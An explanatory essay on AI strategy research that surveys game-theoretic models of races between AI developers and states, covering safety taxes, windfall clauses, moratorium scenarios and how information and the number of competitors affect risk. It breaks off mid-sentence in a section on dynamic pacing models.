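# AI Strategy Research: How Incentives, Coalitions and International Coordination Are Studied for Safe AI Development

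## What AI strategy research is, and the case for it

AI strategy research is the study of how the incentives and choices of companies and states shape the risks of advanced AI, and of ways to change those incentives and choices. It treats companies and states as rivals whose decisions depend partly on what the others do. A researcher might ask whether a company six months ahead of its competitors would use the lead for testing, or whether the Chinese government could believe an American promise to slow down, and what Chinese inspectors would have to see first.

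Technical safety researchers try to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. *AI Governance* (Dafoe 2018), a research agenda from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, distinguishes their work on how to build AI from governance research, which studies the institutions and circumstances in which people build and use it. Dafoe's term "AI governance" covers nearly everything others call AI strategy, and many writers use the two terms interchangeably.

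Day-to-day policy work (drafting a bill, answering a consultation, negotiating a reporting rule) usually starts from an aim that somebody has already chosen. Strategy researchers ask whether the aim is a good one. For example, given a test meant to detect deceptive behaviour in a model, an engineer asks whether the test works, a policy officer asks how to word a requirement to run it, and a strategy researcher asks whether a company will run it properly if it expects its rival to skip it.

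### Origins

Concern about a dangerous race to develop AI predates AI strategy research as a field. Shulman, then at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), reasoned in an abstract for the volume *Singularity Hypotheses* that a lead in AI might bring overwhelming military advantage, so states might pursue even very dangerous research in the hope of gaining it. *Superintelligence* (2014), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, brought the subject to a wide readership. The book is about machines far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and a late chapter discusses what Bostrom called the strategic picture, including how a race changes the risks that developers accept. Brundage (2015) reviewed the book for the journal *Futures* in *Taking superintelligence seriously*.

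Also in 2014, Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, published a post on how to study superintelligence strategy. In *Project guide*, Grace and Muehlhauser suggested that a researcher list the concrete ways in which an AI able to outperform humans at any cognitive job might gain influence over world affairs, but said they had no strong reasons to think their method was the best. AI Impacts' *List of multipolar research projects*, from a workshop in January 2015, collected projects on worlds with several powerful AI systems instead of one, and marked the few that were concrete enough to start on.

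Dafoe's agenda set out the field as an academic subject with three parts: the technical landscape (what AI can do, and how fast it improves), AI politics (how firms, governments and publics respond) and ideal governance (what arrangements people would choose if they could). He motivated the agenda with a scenario in which a leading laboratory concludes that a big push of 6 to 24 months would probably yield superhuman capabilities in areas such as cyber-operations, persuasion or AI research itself. He used it to raise the questions of what the laboratory should do and what everyone else should have prepared.

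The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with large-scale suffering, took a narrower subject. Its agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020), covers how powerful actors with AI might fail to cooperate. They might fight, carry out threats, or stay stuck for long periods in arrangements that all of them dislike. So many agendas have since appeared that Barnard and Robertson compiled a list of them in *AI governance and strategy*.

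MIRI, which had spent most of its history on technical work, turned towards policy from 2023. Its Technical Governance Team published *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which sorts about 400 research questions under four scenarios:

- **Off switch and halt.** Countries build the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI work, and later use them for a moratorium, which might last decades.
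- **US national project.** The US government races to build advanced AI and to gain control over its development worldwide.
- **Light touch.** Private companies keep developing AI with little government intervention, much as they did when the agenda appeared.
- **Threat of sabotage.** States hold one another back by threatening to disrupt any project that gets too far ahead. The idea resembles the deterrence regime that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

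The team rated each scenario on four dangers. "Lock-in" means the world settles into harmful values or conditions, such as a stable global dictatorship.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

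These are judgments by people who regard loss of control as the default outcome of building superintelligence soon. But a reader who thinks loss of control unlikely would still rank the halt first, because it scores at least as well as every alternative in all four columns. The ranking does depend on the halt holding. The agenda lists "difficult to implement" among the drawbacks, but the low ratings seem to be for a halt that succeeds, with no adjustment for the chance that only half the world joins. Most of the disagreement about a halt is about whether rivals would join and stay, which is a strategic question.

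### The argument for the field

The case rests on three premises and a conclusion.

1. Precautions cost time, money or capability. This cost is the safety tax.
2. Each developer gains by being ahead of its rivals.
3. If a system causes a disaster, much of the harm falls on people other than its developer.
4. So a developer may leave a safety method unused even when it knows the method and the method works.

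In *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War*, a 2019 agenda for modelling AI races, Han, Pereira and Lenaerts plausibly assume that following a safety precaution takes more effort and slows a team down. A better basis would be the "safety production function" that Dafoe asks for, which would map inputs such as money, talent, computing power and evaluation time to the safety they produce. If a little more safety means only slightly less speed, and being slightly behind matters little, he expects ordinary institutions to cope. The problem would be much harder if a little more safety meant much less speed and the rewards for relative position were large.

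In Dafoe's definition, large gains from relative advantage also make a contest a race. A firm that cares only about how good its product is can take its time, but a firm that cares about being better than its rival risks falling behind if it does.

The premise about harm describes what economists call an externality, a cost that one party's action imposes on others. Suppose that skipping a three-month evaluation is worth $1 billion to a company and adds a 1% chance of a disaster that would cost the world $1 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion, ten times the gain. But if the company would bear only 5% of the damage, its own expected loss is $500 million. A company that weighs only its own gains and losses would therefore skip the evaluation, even though it knows the risk and how to reduce it.

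The share of the harm that a developer bears matters a great deal here. Han and colleagues point out that a careless AI developer may be the first victim of what it builds, whereas a nuclear power is generally not in direct danger from its own arsenal. In a disaster that kills everyone, the developer loses everything too.

People reject the conclusion for different reasons, and Dafoe lists several positions, often held implicitly. On the "easy" view, preventing catastrophe adds perhaps 1 to 10% to the cost of developing a system, which is so little that developers would rarely be tempted to avoid paying it. Others put the added cost at 10 to 100% but think companies already have enough incentive to pay it, because they don't want to build unsafe products. This group denies that the harm falls mainly on outsiders. A variant accepts that incentives are inadequate today but expects lawsuits,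 regulation and angry customers to correct them after a few accidents, which works only if the early accidents are small enough to learn from. Still others accept all three premises but think humanity will muddle through anyway.

The premise about speed has critics. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* disputes the US government's picture of a contest with one finish line and one victor, arguing that neither America nor China can achieve true dominance. *Killer Apps* (2019), from the Washington defence think tank CNAS, held that falling behind is not the real danger a country faces from AI. Both are more persuasive about governments than about companies, since a company can gain from speed without any finish line if customers, investors and researchers go to whoever is currently ahead.

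MIRI's team, by contrast, doubts that any adequate safety method exists, because it thinks developers have little to no understanding of how their systems work. If so, the tax is a delay of unknown length, and the strategic problem is how to get rivals to wait, which is harder to ask of a company than running a known test.

### One game in three versions

We can state the argument precisely with simple games. In one, two developers each choose to be careful or fast, without knowing what the other will choose. If both are careful, each gets a payoff of 3. If one is fast and the other careful, the fast one gets 4 and the careful one gets 1. If both are fast, each gets 2.

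Each player does better by being fast, whether its rival is careful (4 instead of 3) or fast (2 instead of 1). So both go fast and get 2 each, though both would prefer the 3 each they would get if both were careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Both being fast is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own.

If a disaster caused by haste would also hit the fast developer, and both developers know this, the payoff for being fast against a careful rival drops from 4 to 2.5. Each developer now does better by being careful if the other is careful (3 rather than 2.5), but still does better by being fast if the other is fast (2 rather than 1). The game has become a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, in which both developers being careful is an equilibrium and so is both being fast.

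Finally, suppose technical researchers make care easier, so that a careful developer facing a fast rival gets 2.2 instead of 1. Care is then the better choice whatever the rival does.

| Version | Both careful | Fast against careful | Careful against fast | Both fast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | Both go fast |
| Trust dilemma | 3 | 2.5 | 1 | 2 | Both careful, or both fast |
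| Cheap care | 3 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 2 | Both careful |

Clifton uses the standard terms *greed* and *fear* for two incentives to defect. Greed is the gain from defecting on a cooperator, here the payoff for being fast against a careful rival minus the payoff when both are careful. Fear is the loss from cooperating with a defector, here the payoff when both are fast minus the payoff for being careful against a fast rival. In the prisoner's dilemma, both equal 1. If the disaster also threatens the fast party, greed falls to −0.5 and only fear remains. If being careful also requires less sacrifice, fear falls to −0.2 and there is no longer a dilemma.

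In the trust dilemma, a developer's choice depends on whether it expects its rival to be careful. Let *q* be the probability it assigns to that. Care has an expected payoff of 3*q* + 1(1 − *q*), or 1 + 2*q*, and speed has an expected payoff of 2.5*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or 2 + 0.5*q*. Care is therefore the better choice only when *q* is above two thirds. A developer that puts the probability at 60% will go fast, even though it wants the careful outcome and thinks its rival probably does too. Inspections and credible promises can raise *q*. Technical work lowers the threshold by making care easier. If it raises the payoff from being careful alone from 1 to 1.5 and the other payoffs stay the same, the threshold falls to one half.

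The result is different if the changes happen in the other order. If researchers first make it easier to be careful, while the reward for outrunning a careful rival is still 4, the payoffs match those of Chicken, the game of two drivers heading for each other. Each developer would prefer to be careful if the other is fast, and fast if the other is careful. One probable outcome is that one developer races and the other does not, which is still dangerous if a single fast developer can cause the disaster.

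A large enough technical advance would be enough to make care the better choice. Cheaper care should also help a developer when both are careful, and adding the same 1.2 to that payoff raises it to 4.2, above the 4 for speed. Strategic changes could also be enough. The example keeps the payoff at 2 when both are fast, but a disaster that hurts one fast developer would presumably hurt two. If that payoff fell below 1, care would be the better choice without any technical advance. Technical and strategic work both change payoffs in the same table, so the value of each depends on how far the other has progressed.

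Real rivalries are more complex than a two-by-two table, as Clifton acknowledges. States hold private information, negotiate for years and watch each other. He borrows three explanations from the political scientist James Fearon for why rational parties fight even though fighting is wasteful: they cannot commit to a settlement, they have private information and reasons to misstate it, or they cannot divide what they are fighting over. Clifton thinks the last explanation is the weakest. Suppose two countries want a territory worth 10, one would win a war with probability 0.6, and each would lose 2 by fighting. War is then worth 4 to the stronger country and 2 to the weaker, while a lottery for the territory with the same odds is worth 6 and 4. Both should prefer the lottery, provided that they agree on the odds and the loser will honour the result. The same two conditions recur in every proposal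 for an agreement on AI.

### Objections

Some critics think that the questions are too hard because the arrival of advanced AI can't be repeated as an experiment, the central actors keep their plans secret, and the systems do not yet exist. The usual reply is to break the large question into smaller ones, such as how long a country would need to build its own AI chips, or how a treaty inspector could tell a training run from ordinary computing. These smaller questions can have answers, but it is less clear that the answers would together resolve the large one. MIRI's agenda appeared more than a decade after Muehlhauser's post and is still mostly a list of questions, many of which MIRI itself describes as one or two steps removed from a well-scoped project.

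A more awkward objection is that researchers may not know whether an intervention helps or harms. The game above can show this. Research that makes it easier to be careful is good, but if it also makes hasty development look safer, the payoff for being fast against a careful rival rises from 2.5 back towards 4, and once it passes 3 the temptation to defect returns. (In models of races that unfold over time, faster safety progress likewise does not by itself end racing.) Similarly, Han and colleagues, drawing on Bostrom, note that publishing source code may intensify competition but may also keep a small group from monopolising the benefits. Transparency between rivals can also help or harm. Clifton observes that a country under close watch will struggle to build a doomsday device in secret, but also that a driver in Chicken gains by throwing out the steering wheel only if the other driver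 can see it.

Defenders answer that not knowing whether a measure would help or harm is a reason to study it before acting, and that some measures look good on most assumptions. Han and colleagues give the example of openness about safety techniques. MIRI's team makes a similar claim for the off switch, which it thinks even people who want no halt today should support, because being able to stop commits nobody to stopping. This is a fair defense of research but a weaker one of advocacy, which requires choosing a direction. The off switch could also do harm, since whoever holds it has power over everybody else's AI, and MIRI's team itself rates the risk of lock-in under a halt as medium.

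The last objection is that talk of a race may help to create one. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, granted that this talk reflected real changes: companies were competing for scarce researchers, and China had announced ambitions for global leadership. They examined the risks of the narrative itself as well as those of an actual race, and looked for other ways to describe AI development that would encourage collaboration.

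In 2025 Ó hÉigeartaigh and co-authors returned to the subject, asking who had spread the story. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on that work, describes technology companies promoting the race with China in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. It quotes an essay against safety regulation in which the investor Marc Andreessen says "the single greatest risk of AI" is that China "wins global dominance". It also names Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, who both promoted the race and studied it as a co-author of *Superintelligence Strategy*.

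How much the objection matters depends on which game the developers are in. In a prisoner's dilemma, talk changes little, since each developer does better by racing whatever it believes about its rival. In a trust dilemma, talk can decide the outcome. If speeches and advertisements lower each side's estimate of the other's caution from 70% to 60%, the estimate falls below the two-thirds threshold, and both sides race although neither wanted to. Governments have misjudged rivals in this way before, and some past races were based on such errors.

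Researchers reply that silence about racing would not remove the incentives to race, and that nobody can design an agreement between rivals without describing the rivalry. Both points are right, but saying what would cause a race ("if each side believes this, both will speed up") is different from saying that one is happening, and much public writing on AI strategy starts with the first and ends up doing the second. The field would do well to establish case by case whether a race exists and what kind it is.

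### What each kind of evidence can supply

Formal models show what follows from stated incentives. Han and colleagues want to use them to find out how the number of competing teams, their perception of risk and their unequal abilities change the outcome of a race. Models cannot establish whether the real payoff for speed is closer to 4 or to 2.5. Simulations extend the models to cases too complicated to solve by hand, and experiments, usually with small stakes, test whether people play as the theory predicts.

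Wargames put people, sometimes officials, into a scenario and let them react to one another. They reveal moves that no modeller had thought of, but each game is a single run with a few players, under rules its designers wrote. Surveys measure beliefs, including beliefs about what rivals intend (the *q* of the trust dilemma), but not what respondents would do under pressure.

Historical cases are useful because the stakes were real, but they transfer imperfectly to AI. Han and colleagues explain why for the two most popular comparisons, climate policy and nuclear weapons. In climate policy, countries are reluctant to pay for a benefit that everyone shares, whereas the winner of an AI race gains an advantage over the others. A nuclear arsenal, they note, seldom endangers its owner, whereas an AI system may endanger its developer. Verification studies examine whether one party could detect another's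 cheating soon enough to respond, and how much secret information the checks would reveal.

The behavior of AI companies and governments is the most direct evidence about the actors who matter now. But this evidence is recent, and much of it comes from the companies' own accounts.

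## Models in which rivals choose once between speed and safety

The two-by-two games leave out how far ahead one developer is, how much safety it gives up for speed, and how much luck decides the winner. Researchers have added these factors to models in which each rival still chooses only once. Each picks a level of safety, one rival wins, and in most versions the winner's choice alone determines the chance of disaster.

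### A leader and a laggard

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, set out the model that many later ones extend. The journal *AI & Society* published it in 2016. Its rules are short:

1. Each team has a capability *c* between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely.
2. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
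3. A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI.
4. That AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, where *s* is the winner's safety level.
5. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it.

The number *e* is the winner's advantage, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) explains that an *e* of 0.4 means the team considers a rival's safe win 40% as bad as a disaster.

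Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the laggard can overtake it by choosing a safety level just below *s* − *D*. That gives the laggard a payoff of almost *s* − *D*, whereas staying behind gives it (1 − *e*)*s*. So it has no reason to overtake as long as

(1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − *D*, which simplifies to *s* ≤ *D*/*e*.

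The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing the race, so it chooses a safety level of *D*/*e*, or 1 if *D*/*e* is above 1.

With a lead of 0.1 and *e* = 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.25, so the risk of disaster is 75%. If the leader chose 0.5 instead, the laggard could win with a safety level just under 0.4, which would give it an expected payoff of almost 0.4, compared with 0.3 if it stayed behind. At 0.25, the laggard would get about 0.15 whether it overtook the leader or stayed behind, so it doesn't try to overtake. If *e* is only 0.1, the same lead is enough for the leader to choose complete safety.

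The 75% risk leaves both teams worse off than if both were completely safe. The leader gets 0.25 instead of 1, and the laggard gets 0.15 instead of 0.6.

Bova and colleagues used the model to study a windfall clause, a pledge by every developer to give away a share of any enormous profits from AI. Such a pledge makes losing less bad and so reduces *e*. Suppose the teams in the example pledge 77% of the prize to causes they like nearly as much as their own profits, so that they regard a donation as 10% as bad as a disaster. The effective *e* falls from 0.4 to 0.1, and the leader becomes completely safe. The leader's payoff rises from 0.25 to about 0.92 and the laggard's from 0.15 to about 0.83, so both would sign if they believed that the winner would pay. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a company with such a windfall might be powerful enough to disrupt any legal proceedings.

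### What the teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues solved the model for *n* teams under three assumptions about information. If no team knows any capability, including its own, each chooses safety μ/(*en*). If each knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1). If every team knows every capability, the top team chooses *D*/*e*, where *D* is its lead over the second. Safety is capped at 1 in all three cases.

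The overall risk of disaster is the average over all the capabilities that teams might have. The table uses *e* = 0.4. When μ is 1, the gap between the least and most capable possible teams is as large as what a team loses by going from no safety to complete safety. When μ is 4, the gap is four times that loss, so capability matters much more than cutting corners.

| What teams know | 2 teams, μ = 1 | 5 teams, μ = 1 | 2 teams, μ = 4 | 5 teams, μ = 4 |
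|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 52% | 68% | 4% | 2% |
| Every team's capability | 35% | 60% | 10% | 22% |

In every column, the race is safest when teams do not know where they stand. A team in that position cannot tell whether cutting corners on safety would win it the race or only add danger to a race it would have won anyway. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers were close to this position, because nobody knew how hard AI was to build. This is a poor description of companies that publish test scores with every new model, since the scores give rivals some idea of where they stand.

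Whether it is safer for teams to know their rivals' capabilities or only their own depends on μ. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, so the winner is reckless only if every team is weak. This is unlikely when capabilities vary widely, and even less likely with more teams, which is why going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4% to 2%. If every team knows all the others' capabilities, the leader takes risks when a rival is close behind, which is more likely with more teams.

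Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped the assumption that the highest score always wins. In their model, a side whose score is higher by *k* wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*mk*)), where *m* measures how decisive the race is. A score advantage of 0.1 gives a 62% chance of winning when *m* is 5 and a 99% chance when *m* is 50. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches that of Armstrong and colleagues, in which the leader's safety is *D*/*e*.

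More decisive races are usually more dangerous, since a small sacrifice of safety improves the odds of winning by more. Decisiveness also affects whether it is safer for rivals to know each other's capabilities. In the main example of Emery-Xu and colleagues (μ = 1.44 and *e* = 0.9), public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge when decisiveness (*m*) is above about 6, and safer when it is below. Rivals compete less when they learn that they are far apart, but they cut corners when they learn that they are close, and cutting corners improves their odds most in a decisive race.

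Another version of the model also counts the loser's precautions, which would matter if both sides tested dangerous systems during the race. Safety falls because each side gets less of the benefit of its own care. This version seems closer to an industry in which several companies release powerful models within months of each other.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with four historical cases. In one, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 of turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force believed it was far behind, and the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had 4. The case fits a model in which a state that thinks it is weak takes more risks. But the four cases seem to have been picked to match the four combinations of information and gap. The model also leaves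 out war, which was the main danger of a missile build-up.

### Whether more competitors make a race more dangerous

Two recent models that share an author differ on the effect of the number of competitors. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. If the industry's total resources stay the same but are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. AGI then tends to arrive sooner and is more likely to end in disaster when it does.

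They also find that when the number of firms rises above a critical level, achieving AGI changes from an expected gain for a firm to an expected loss, but the firms still race. Dziuda explained in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the authors work, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety reverses at the same critical number. With few firms, extra resources can increase safety as well as speed, so a cap on computing power could make a concentrated industry less safe.

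Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, had reached nearly the opposite conclusion about how the number of competitors affects risk. In his model, each player decides how far to loosen the restrictions on its technology, and the technology destroys everyone if any player passes an unknown threshold. Only the least restrained player determines the risk, so a player that is more careful than its rivals reduces its chance of winning without making anyone safer. In equilibrium, all players are therefore equally reckless. A single developer would be safer than two, but adding a third or fourth makes players less reckless, because taking extra risk is less likely to decide who wins when there are more competitors.

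Polborn's formula makes two the worst number of competitors only if the most reckless player values victory less than it fears catastrophe, with both measured against surviving as a loser. If it values victory more, three competitors are worse than two. Armstrong and colleagues favoured merging teams in most situations, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that consolidation can help. In Polborn's model, however, merging three companies into two could be a mistake, and the only merger sure to help is one that leaves a single developer. A government that wants fewer AI companies to improve safety would therefore need to know which of these models its industry resembles.

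### Which game are the United States and China playing?

Many opponents of a pause in AI development treat the rivalry between the two countries as a prisoner's dilemma. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that if a government took superintelligence seriously enough to fear it, that government would also see that a few months' delay could leave it permanently behind. He expected any arms control agreement to be very unstable in a close race. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes this passage in order to dispute it.

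According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a May 2026 preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, Katzke and Futerman took the opposing view in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025). They argued that the race is a trust dilemma, because racing raises the risks of war and of losing control so much that each state would prefer mutual restraint. In 2026, Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, combined the two positions in one model. In their model, the outcome depends on what states gain during the race, what they believe about the downsides, and when they expect AGI.

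Other researchers question how much the winner of a race would gain. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that international cooperation, perhaps with some careful deterrence, would deliver most of the benefits of racing at much lower risk. Roussel and colleagues credit them with challenging the idea that the winner gets a decisive advantage. In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), Arbel and Tokson deny that the contest with China is a race.

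So the disagreement is about payoffs: whether winning brings dominance, and how much worse losing control would be than coming second.

### Four outcomes for two states

Roussel and colleagues built a model to find where one game turns into the other. Two of the authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad agreement that it can be built safely. Two states each choose to race or to pause, and four quantities decide what is best for them:

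- **Capability gap (Δ).** How far the frontrunner is ahead of the laggard.
- **Winner's advantage (*W*).** How much better it is to win safely than to see the rival win safely, from 0 to 1.
- **Cost of uncontrolled superintelligence (*C*).** How bad a loss of control would be for both states, measured against a safe win worth 1. A *C* of 5 is a loss five times as large as that gain.
- **Technological uncertainty (σ).** How far luck decides the winner.

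A state's safety level is 1 if it pauses and 0.85 if it races, so a racing state's victory carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Racing also adds 0.15 to a state's effective capability when its rival pauses.

Suppose two states are equal (Δ = 0), with *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1. If both pause or both race, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one races, the formula in the appendix gives it a chance of 1/(1 + exp(−0.15/0.1)), or about 82%. With *C* = 5, if the rival pauses, racing has an expected payoff of 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × 5), or about 0.08, and pausing has one of 0.5, so pausing is clearly better. If the rival races, the expected payoff is −0.43 for pausing and −0.33 for racing, so racing is better.

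| Cost *C* | Both pause | Race against pause | Pause against race | Both race | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 | Preemption: both race |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.43 | −0.33 | Trust: both pause, or both race |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 | Harmony: both pause |

For these two states the boundaries lie at *C* = 1.59 and *C* = 8.86. The first row is a prisoner's dilemma and the second a trust dilemma. At *C* = 5 a state should pause if it thinks its rival is more than about 20% likely to pause, a much lower threshold than the two-thirds in the earlier example.

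Roussel and colleagues call the fourth outcome subversion, and it requires unequal states. When the frontrunner has a lead of 0.2 and *C* is 2, the frontrunner pauses whatever the laggard does, since it will probably win anyway. The laggard races, because racing raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) expect more restraint from laggards when the two sides are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable. In their model, the laggard then leaves a risky technology unused unless it catches up.

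They conclude that a moratorium can be in each state's own interest, and the model supports this as a possibility. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the choice of when to deploy and concludes instead that even an existential risk shared by everyone does not restrain the rivals.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The possibility of a catastrophe worse than defeat, which Roussel and colleagues present as an advance on Armstrong and colleagues, changes nothing mathematically. Adding a constant to all of a player's payoffs, or dividing them all by the same positive number, doesn't change its choices. Adding *C* to each payoff and dividing by 1 + *C* makes a safe win worth 1, a catastrophe 0 and a rival's safe win 1 − *W*/(1 + *C*). These are the payoffs in Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model, with *e* equal to *W*/(1 + *C*). Roussel and colleagues' formula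 for winning is also the same as Emery-Xu and colleagues', with *m* equal to 1/σ.

This simplifies the dispute over the two dilemmas, because doubting that winning brings dominance and strongly fearing a loss of control are both reasons for a lower *e*. For the two equal states above, the game is a prisoner's dilemma if *e* is above about 0.39, a trust dilemma if it is between 0.10 and 0.39, and harmony if it is below 0.10.

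Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that if both sides know the gap and can choose any level of safety, there is only one equilibrium. A trust dilemma has two equilibria, so it arises here only because the states must choose between a full pause and a race at exactly 15% risk. If they could choose freely, two equal states would settle on a safety level of 2σ/*e*, or 1 if that is lower. At *C* = 5 this means complete safety, because a state racing at a safety level of 0.85 gains by adding a little more safety even if its rival does not. At *C* = 2 they would settle on 0.6, a 40% risk, although a mutual pause would be stable in the two-choice version.

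Roussel and colleagues defend limiting states to two choices as closer to how governments decide. This is reasonable, since a treaty may need a clear line that inspectors can check. But they also expect a middle option, continuing with more safety, to be rational only in very specific circumstances, whereas equal states with a full range of options would choose something short of complete safety whenever *C* is below 4.

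The boundaries also move a great deal when the other numbers change, as the same formulas show for two equal states:

| Assumptions | Prisoner's dilemma if *C* is below | Harmony if *C* is above |
|---|---|---|
| *W* = 1, σ = 0.1, 15% risk from racing | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| σ = 0.2 instead | 0.76 | 2.16 |
| *W* = 0.7 instead | 0.81 | 5.91 |
| 5% risk from racing instead | 2.93 | 5.16 |

Doubling the uncertainty at *C* = 5 turns a trust dilemma into harmony. Lowering the risk of racing to 5% at *C* = 2 turns a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma. Nobody knows σ to within a factor of two or has a way to measure it. The same is true of capability, which these models express in units of the safety a team would have to give up to match it.

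Roussel and colleagues base their 15% estimate on surveys of AI researchers. The surveys measured how likely respondents thought very bad outcomes were overall, but the model requires the extra risk from racing instead of pausing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials might knowingly accept a double-digit chance of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

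A bigger problem is that a state that pauses in the model can still win, and the superintelligence it then builds is certain to be safe. Two paused states therefore share the full prize at no risk. A real moratorium would give neither state superintelligence while it lasted, and it would lead to safe superintelligence only if researchers used the time to find a way to build it. If MIRI's team is right that no adequate safety method exists, the payoff of 0.5 for a mutual pause is too high, unless a world without superintelligence is worth about as much. Lowering that payoff weakens the case for pausing, though a large enough *C* would still outweigh the reduction.

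The restriction to two states also matters. Roussel and colleagues expect additional states to make a pause harder to sustain, citing Armstrong and colleagues. But that result depends on what the players know, and Polborn's model suggests the opposite. Roussel and colleagues also treat each state as a single decision-maker, though they acknowledge that a US president facing an election may have reasons to race that the country as a whole does not.

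A smaller winner's advantage never makes the race more dangerous in the models of Armstrong, Emery-Xu, Roussel and their colleagues, whether players choose from two options or many. The direction of this effect is more robust than any of the boundaries above, so sharing the benefits of AI is a safer recommendation to draw from this work than publishing or hiding capabilities.

Roussel and colleagues end by arguing that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because governments and the public now take loss of control more seriously. They cite open letters, opinion polls, the Bletchley Declaration that 28 countries signed in 2023, and the safety institutes founded since. This is reasonable evidence that the perceived danger has risen. But *C* measures the danger relative to the value of winning, and governments may also value winning more than they used to. The White House, for example, called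 its 2025 AI plan "Winning the Race".

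## Models of races that unfold over time

In the models above, each rival chooses once and cannot respond to the other's choice. AI developers make the choice again every month and see at least some of what their rivals release. A firm can therefore hold back for as long as its rival does, and speed up if the rival speeds up. This makes restraint less risky, but it also gives a firm a reason to hide its progress, because a rival can respond only to progress it can see.

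### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, asked when two profit-maximising firms would pace AI development without a government to make them. Their model has four parts:

1. Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any time. Its capability is the total of its past speeds.
2. A safety threshold marks how much capability safety research and institutions can handle. It advances at a fixed rate *g*, between 0 and 1.
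3. There is no risk while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms face a hazard rate, a chance of disaster per unit of time. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good.
4. A firm with capability *A* whose rival has capability *B* earns profits of exp(α*A* − β*B*), where α is larger than β. Its own progress raises its profits and its rival's progress lowers them, but equal progress by both raises both firms' profits.

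Suppose that the hazard above the threshold is a constant λ, that both firms start exactly on the threshold, and that they discount future profits at rate *r*. If both advance at speed *g*, profits grow at *g*(α − β) without risk, which is worth 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)) times current annual profit. If both race, profits grow at α − β but may end at any moment, which is worth 1/(*r* + λ − (α − β)). Pacing pays at least as well as racing when

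*r* − *g*(α − β) ≤ *r* + λ − (α − β), which simplifies to λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the extra profit growth from racing. If *g* is 0.5 and α − β is 0.1, profits grow by 10% a year in a race and by 5% under pacing, so pacing is in the firms' interest only when the hazard is at least 0.05 a year. Even at 0.04 a year, which adds up to a one-in-three chance of disaster over a decade, both firms would still prefer to race. Fudenberg and Koh count only lost profits as the harm from a disaster, and they note that firms would find it easier to pace if they also cared about the harm to everyone else.

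### When pacing holds

Two firms may both prefer pacing and still race, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Fudenberg and Koh therefore looked for equilibria in which each firm's speed depends only on the current positions of the two firms and the threshold. They compared always racing with a pacing strategy, in which a firm that is behind races until it draws level, and the leader waits for it if waiting benefits the leader. Once level, the two firms pause until safety catches up and then advance at its pace.

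There are three regions, which for a constant hazard are:

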